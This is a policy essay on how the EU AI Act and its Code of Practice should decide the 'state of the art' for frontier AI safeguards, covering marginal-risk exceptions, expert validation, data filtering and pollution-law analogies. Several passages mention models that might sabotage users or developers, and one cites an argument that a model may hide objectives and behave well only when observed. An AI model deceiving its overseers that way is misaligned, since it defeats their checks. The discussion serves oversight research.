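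The statement isn't a decision, and the Office hasn't applied it to anyone. It also leaves open what happens when the exception becomes common. If one provider releases an unsafe model and four others invoke their clauses in response, each of the four may have acted in exceptional circumstances, but most providers would now be using weaker safeguards and might come to accept them as best practice. The Office's best argument for refusing to lower the standard in response is that the duty to mitigate systemic risks in Article 55 doesn't mention competitors.

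### What has spread, and how fast

Anthropic hoped from the start that its policy would cause a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards, but the record is mixed.

Frameworks themselves spread quickly. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones "within a few months". OpenAI's first version came three months after Anthropic's, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind's came eight months after, a few days before an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. At the summit, companies promised governments to publish frameworks. The twelve companies in SaferAI's study had kept that promise, but six others, including Mistral AI, had not. The EU Code, California and New York then made the practice a duty. Imitation, government pressure and law each played a part, so the speed of the later spread is weak evidence of what companies would have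 done on their own.

Classifiers against biological misuse are a better test, because none of these laws requires them by name. Anthropic published plans in October 2024 for classifiers that would check requests and answers in real time, and switched them on for relevant models in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). By February 2026, according to its announcement of version 3.0, some other companies had introduced similar ones. A costly safeguard had therefore begun to spread within nine months of its first use. However, Anthropic has an interest in saying that others followed it, and it doesn't name them. Other developers might also have arrived at the same solution independently once their models became equally good at biology.

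Risk officers are much cheaper than classifiers, but the practice of appointing them spread less. Anthropic's first policy provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive responsible for carrying it out. Two years later, SaferAI gave Anthropic 75% for this position. No other company scored above 25%, and eight scored zero. Cost can't explain the difference, since a large company can easily afford one more executive. Managers have less reason to copy this practice because a risk officer may tell the chief executive to wait, whereas a classifier solves a problem that every developer of such a model has.

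Published risk reports are newer. In 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI scored as well as Anthropic for promising to disclose information about their models' risks, usually at release. Anthropic has since gone further, promising when it released Claude Opus 4.5 to report on the risk that more capable models might sabotage their users or developers. It made this promise because it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research. It published the first report under that promise in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6, and now reports on the risks of all its public models every three to six months. The public may see only summaries of the Model Reports that the EU Code requires.

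Exceptions can spread among developers just as safeguards can. Anthropic and OpenAI had marginal-risk clauses by the spring of 2025, and Google DeepMind added one to its framework that September. Google DeepMind may have reached the idea on its own, but either way, a survey of industry practice at the end of 2025 would have shown that such clauses were better established than risk officers.

### Signs of what companies actually do

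Most evidence about how companies behave comes from the companies themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests lacked basic methods for bringing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed little risk. It then lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the short deadline had led to rushed work. That reason is plausible, but the company still relaxed its own standard after failing to meet it.

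In February 2026, Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October 2026 with an automated system, based on its own comparison with the results of bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. If that comparison holds up, the system is a good candidate for the state of the art in testing safeguards, which the EU Code requires signatories to match. Other developers would need to know how the system works before they could match it.

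Upcoming enforcement seems to have affected at least what companies publish. On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission gained its power to fine, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had explained how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. The timing suggests that the law mattered, although a company can describe existing practices in new terms without changing them.

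In November, Anthropic activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). At the same time, the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

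A pause in general release is narrower than the pause in development that Anthropic promised in 2023, but it still puts a company with close competitors at a disadvantage. Under version 3.4, Anthropic may pause release even when none of its commitments about competitors applies. It may also end the pause if OpenAI or Google releases a stronger model first, unless one of those commitments requires it to wait.

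## Who should decide that the benchmark has moved?

Anthropic has promised to match competitors' safeguards when they are better than its own, and it judges for itself whether they are. That is reasonable for a voluntary promise. But where the law requires developers to keep up with the state of the art, deciding that the benchmark has moved also determines when some developers start breaking the law, so developers shouldn't make that decision alone.

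Suppose one provider, Birch, publishes test results for its filter in March 2027, while the filter of another provider, Alder, still lets through ten times as many attacks. If providers decide, Birch's filter becomes the benchmark once enough of them accept it. Providers know best what works with millions of customers, but Alder would have a say in a decision that affects its own costs. A regulator could tell every provider in September that it expects similar results, provided its staff understand the evidence. A standards body would consult widely and write down the details, but this might take until 2030. Independent experts could repeat Birch's tests within weeks and have less money at stake, but nobody has to obey them. A court would hear both sides, but only if somebody brought a case, and it might not rule until 2032, after everyone had stopped using the filter.

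These candidates can share the work. Experts are the best people to judge whether Birch's filter stops more attacks, because that is a question of fact. Deciding whether Alder must replace its own filter, and by when, involves law and policy and needs someone with legal authority.

### What the EU has now

In the EU that authority is the Commission, acting through the AI Office. If the Commission fines Alder, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. According to a recital in the Code's safety chapter, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories must interpret the chapter in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The Office could therefore publish its view of the state of the art without waiting for a case or amending the Code.

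The Commission can ask the Scientific Panel for advice. It appointed the panel's 60 independent experts for two-year terms (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most work at universities, according to the Commission, and they held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a simple majority of the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which allows the Commission to investigate the model and request measures. With the support of a third of its members, the panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider, but the AI Office may refuse.

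The panel's listed tasks do not include deciding what counts as state of the art, although helping to develop evaluation methods comes close. When signatories identify a model's risks, the Code requires them to take into account relevant information that the panel has published or sent them. The Code has no similar rule for a panel statement that one safeguard works better than another.

Companies have their own forum, the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The European Commission says the Taskforce's purpose is to apply the Code coherently, and lists 21 full signatories plus xAI. Many of them, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, aren't known for frontier models. At the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office gave its view of marginal-risk clauses and explained how providers can learn about risks by analysing how customers use a model, CADE reports.

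The AI Act doesn't mention the Taskforce, so its members can't bind the Office, a court or a company that hasn't signed. But they could influence what counts as best practice. If all the providers of models with systemic risk endorsed a written exam at a meeting, the minutes would be excellent evidence that they accepted it as best practice. Outside researchers who knew of a better test wouldn't be there to object.

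The European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may propose a quicker procedure for updates. On that schedule, the first review is due by July 2027. The reviews matter most for the Code's fixed requirements, such as 256-bit encryption, which can't change without an amendment.

### The standards route

A provider may rely on the Code only until the EU has a harmonised standard for the same duties. The Commission can ask standards bodies to write standards for general-purpose models (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*), but it hadn't done so as of May 2026, according to *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents.

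The two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have struggled to finish their standards for high-risk systems. In October 2025, they told a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must then assess each standard before companies can rely on it for a presumption of conformity. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) attributes the legislature's choice of a code of practice for general-purpose models to this slowness. The bodies also faced a complaint to the European Ombudsman about their transparency and the range of experts on their AI committee.

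*Boiling the Frog* argues that the standards system should keep deciding what counts as the state of the art, and that it should be sped up rather than supplemented with a permanent body that rules case by case. Faster standards would give companies more certainty, but would probably also lower the benchmark. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes the Commission's request for AI standards, which defines the state of the art as what is "accepted as good practice in technology" and says it need not include "the latest scientific research still in an experimental stage". The Code's definition, by contrast, starts with the forefront of research. A new university test for biological risk might therefore count under the Code but stop counting once a standard replaced the Code, unless the Commission wrote a more demanding definition into its request.

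*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) suggests that standards bodies maintain a repository of best practices, with each practice's limitations and the risks it addresses, and update it faster than the standards themselves. The proposal concerns robustness tests, but it could work for safeguards too. Somebody would have to keep the repository current, and the paper notes that a similar OECD catalogue is out of date.

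### The proposal to let experts validate

Eder and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for the Code in an April 2026 memo. Because the Code places the state of the art beyond best practice, they argue that acceptance by providers can't be the test for both. They want the wider expert community, including academics, civil society and independent specialists, to validate the state of the art. A provider or a student could still advance it, but either would need support such as peer review, an independent reproduction of the results, or a structured survey of experts.

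A measure would then have to meet three criteria, which Eder and colleagues base on precedents in EU law:

- **Availability.** Providers must be able to adopt the measure with existing technology. If publishing a method would help attackers, partial disclosure may be enough.
- **Proportionality.** The measure's effectiveness and the level of risk must justify its burden.
- **Verifiability.** People other than the provider must be able to check the claim, which requires clear documentation and, for tests, results that others can reproduce.

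The process has three steps. First, somebody monitors where safeguards fail or are missing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) begins this work by mapping where experts disagree and who could resolve the disagreements. Second, anyone with a solution sends the evidence for it to the AI Office through a secure channel. Third, the Office assesses the measure, with an opinion from the Scientific Panel if the claim is contested, and announces whether the state of the art has changed.

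The results would go into a register, with sensitive details open only to some readers. Alder could look up what the Office expected of it, which would answer much of Wyndham's fair-notice objection. Eder and colleagues add that the Taskforce informs only providers, whereas a register would also show researchers which problems still need work.

### Should developers remove dangerous biology from training data?

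A developer can try to keep a model from learning about biological weapons by deleting the relevant texts before training. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several fairly small models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, on filtered data. They then tried to teach the models the missing material, using up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about biological threats. The models resisted this far better than models with older protections, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in the prompt or let them search for it.

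A developer about to train a model can use the method, since it is published and the filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed. Applying it to a finished model would mean retraining from scratch, so any new benchmark should cover only training that starts after a certain date. Developers could object that a result for small models may not hold for much larger ones.

Whether removing dangerous knowledge from a model is proportionate depends on how the developer releases the model. Output filters don't protect models with downloadable weights, so removing the knowledge may be one of the few protections that last. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can check every answer, so it gains less from removal. In either case, removal might make the model less useful to vaccine researchers.

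The published models are fairly easy to verify because other laboratories can attack them. Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial developer's training data, but with enough access they can test its model for the dangerous knowledge and measure how quickly further training restores it.

On this evidence, the AI Office could reasonably make data filtering the benchmark for new models with downloadable weights, once someone has confirmed the result at a larger scale. The case is weaker for other models. The criteria don't determine how much of a model's usefulness to vaccine researchers the public should give up for a given reduction in risk. Experts can measure both, but a public authority should make that choice and be accountable for it.

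### Wording, cost and secrecy

The Code's wording supports only part of the proposal. The glossary's definition of the state of the art doesn't mention providers' agreement, so Eder and colleagues are right that such agreement can't settle the matter. But the definition doesn't mention validation by experts either. The best support for it is in the rules requiring evaluations to be reproducible, which a signatory can show through peer review or reproduction by outsiders. No similar rule covers filters. Proportionality to cost has even less support in the text. The AI Office could adopt all three criteria as guidance, but a company could challenge them in court if the Office used them to demand more than Article 55 does.

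Requiring validation could also delay changes to the benchmark. The proposal resembles the middle grade in the *Kalkar* judgment, which requires sound tests but not general use. A lone researcher with a correct warning would have to wait until somebody reproduced the work, and Alder could meanwhile continue as before. The delay seems acceptable for safeguards, because a bad safeguard that becomes compulsory does damage everywhere at once. The Office shouldn't wait as long before acting on warnings that a safeguard has failed.

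Somebody must also pay for the checking. If three experts each spent the Code's suggested 20 business days reproducing a claim, 30 claims a year would take 1,800 working days, or about eight full-time staff. That is more than a fifth of the AI Office's evaluation unit in July 2026. Panel members can receive pay for specific tasks, but the Office would probably still have to check only the most important claims. If submitters paid instead, the student couldn't afford a check, although Birch could.

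A provider also gains little by submitting its best method, since success would help its rivals catch up. Evidence is therefore likely to come mostly from academics, who often lack access to the largest models, and from companies that sell tests or filters and would profit if the Office made their products the benchmark. The panel's rules help because its members publish declarations of interest and may not take instructions from anyone.

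Experts can judge some secret methods by their results. If Birch gave panel members confidential access, they could attack its filter without seeing the design and confirm that only 3 attempts in 100 succeed. That would satisfy verifiability, but the filter still wouldn't be available to Alder. Partial disclosure would solve this only if it let Alder's engineers build something comparable. Otherwise the Office should set the result as a target and allow time to develop a method that meets it, as American regulators did with lead in factory air.

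Results aren't enough to verify safeguards against every risk. *Position* (2026) argues that observing a model and reading its developer's documents can't establish that it has no hidden objectives, because the model might behave well only when observed. The paper rates 21 laws and governance schemes by whether anyone can check the claims they depend on. California's SB 53 gets the worst rating, and the EU Code falls in the middle. If the paper is right, experts would need access to a model's internals to verify a safeguard against loss of control. Until they had that access, the verifiability criterion would keep such safeguards off the register, even if the public badly needed them.

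### How the EU does this for factories

The EU has long used a similar process for industrial pollution. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, officials, companies and environmental groups exchange information about the "best available techniques" for an industry. A Commission office in Seville runs working groups and drafts a reference document. After the member states vote, the Commission adopts the main conclusions as a binding decision. National authorities must update permits for existing plants to match within four years.

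The working group starts from questionnaires that plants fill in about their equipment and emissions. The Seville office then proposes a range of emissions that plants using the best techniques achieve in normal operation. Suppose three well-equipped plants emit 20, 30 and 50 units of a pollutant and a badly equipped one emits 80. The range might be 20 to 50. Unlike the American rule based on the best 12%, the process has no formula for setting the range, so the group argues about which plants count and how to treat a bad month. Members who disagree can have their reasons recorded. The documents also list promising techniques that aren't yet ready, so companies can see what may come next.

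A range lets authorities choose a weak limit. The Commission's 2020 evaluation of the directive found that they generally set permit limits at the lenient end, which in this example means 50 even if the plant could achieve 25. A 2024 amendment requires them to set the strictest limit the plant can achieve with the best techniques.

The process is slow. The directive's recitals set a goal of publishing a new document within eight years of the last one. For large power stations, the previous document dated from 2006, the review began in 2011, and the Commission adopted the conclusions in July 2017. Existing plants had until August 2021 to comply. In January 2021, an EU court annulled the decision at Poland's request because the member states had voted under the wrong rules, but the court kept the limits in force until the Commission adopted them again.

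Environmental groups suspect that industry has too much influence. Greenpeace, in *Smoke and Mirrors* (2015), found that 183 of the 352 members of the power station group worked for the regulated companies or their lobby groups, and that some of these sat in national delegations. The Commission, in its own evaluation, regarded the cooperation as a strength. Counting members doesn't show who got their way, and the final limits passed even though Poland and Germany, which both burned a lot of coal, voted against them. Still, companies supply most of the data, and a campaigner can't easily prove that a plant could do better than its owner reports.

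The questionnaires are worth copying for AI, but not the ten-year timetable, because a filter from the start of the process would be useless by the end. Anonymity would also be a problem, because everyone would recognise Birch's figures among six sets, whereas a power station's can be anonymous among hundreds. Under the 2024 amendment, officials and environmental groups may see confidential business data if they sign a secrecy agreement, but competitors may not. To solve this, the AI Office could show Birch's results to the Scientific Panel on the same terms and tell Alder only the level it has to reach.

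### Drafting choices that could stop a slide

Whoever decides, the text of the law can make it harder for the benchmark to fall or stand still.

A **floor that cannot fall** would keep the duty in place even if Birch left the market or developers weakened their safeguards together. But a developer that can never withdraw a safeguard will hesitate to introduce it. Some safeguards also turn out to be mistakes, such as a filter that blocks vaccine research and stops no attackers. If the AI Office could lower the floor to correct such mistakes, companies would focus their lobbying on that exception. The floor also needs a fixed version of the test, because otherwise better attacks could put Birch in breach even if its filter had not become any worse.

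A **named reference group** makes clear whose practice counts. But naming companies gives them power over the standard, and any list goes out of date. A list written in 2022 would have missed xAI, founded in 2023. A description works better, such as every provider of a model with systemic risk, plus any published method that two independent laboratories have reproduced. The university's test could then count, and six companies would find it harder to keep the benchmark low.

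Scheduled reviews seem to have helped Japan's efficiency programme, but EPA missed its review deadline for chrome platers. A deadline is of little use if missing it has no consequences. The law could therefore make the best independently reproduced result on the register the benchmark if the Office hasn't finished its review in time. Companies that wanted a milder benchmark would then have a reason to help the Office finish. The risk is that a routine delay, such as an official's illness, could make an unsuitable safeguard compulsory.

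Under the Code, a company needn't disclose that it has found a better method than its rivals use. A **duty to disclose better methods** could require it to tell the AI Office within, say, 30 days of adopting one. This would address secrecy directly, but companies might then develop fewer better methods. Birch may not spend $5 million on a filter if the Office will soon require Alder to match it, and a leak of the filter's design could help attackers. Requiring Birch to report only the filter's results and cost would reduce both problems. If Alder needed the design, the Office could require it to pay Birch for a licence, though somebody would have to set the price.

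An **absolute risk limit** could help even if the best available safeguard isn't good enough, unlike the other four devices, which compare developers with one another or with what research has achieved. The law might forbid any model that adds more than 1 in 100,000 a year to the chance of an epidemic, regardless of what competitors do. If no safeguard kept a model within that limit, nobody could release it, as in the strictest German grade for nuclear plants. The Code's rule on acceptable risk is a much weaker version, because each signatory sets its own limit.

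However, nobody can measure such a probability, and a developer that needs a particular number will find a consultant to produce it. An official who distrusts the estimate has no better one. For now, a more practical limit would name results that testers can observe. The law could, for example, forbid public access to a model if independent biologists, after a month of trying, can get it to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. That test would miss some risks, but a developer that failed it couldn't defend itself by showing that its competitors' models failed too.
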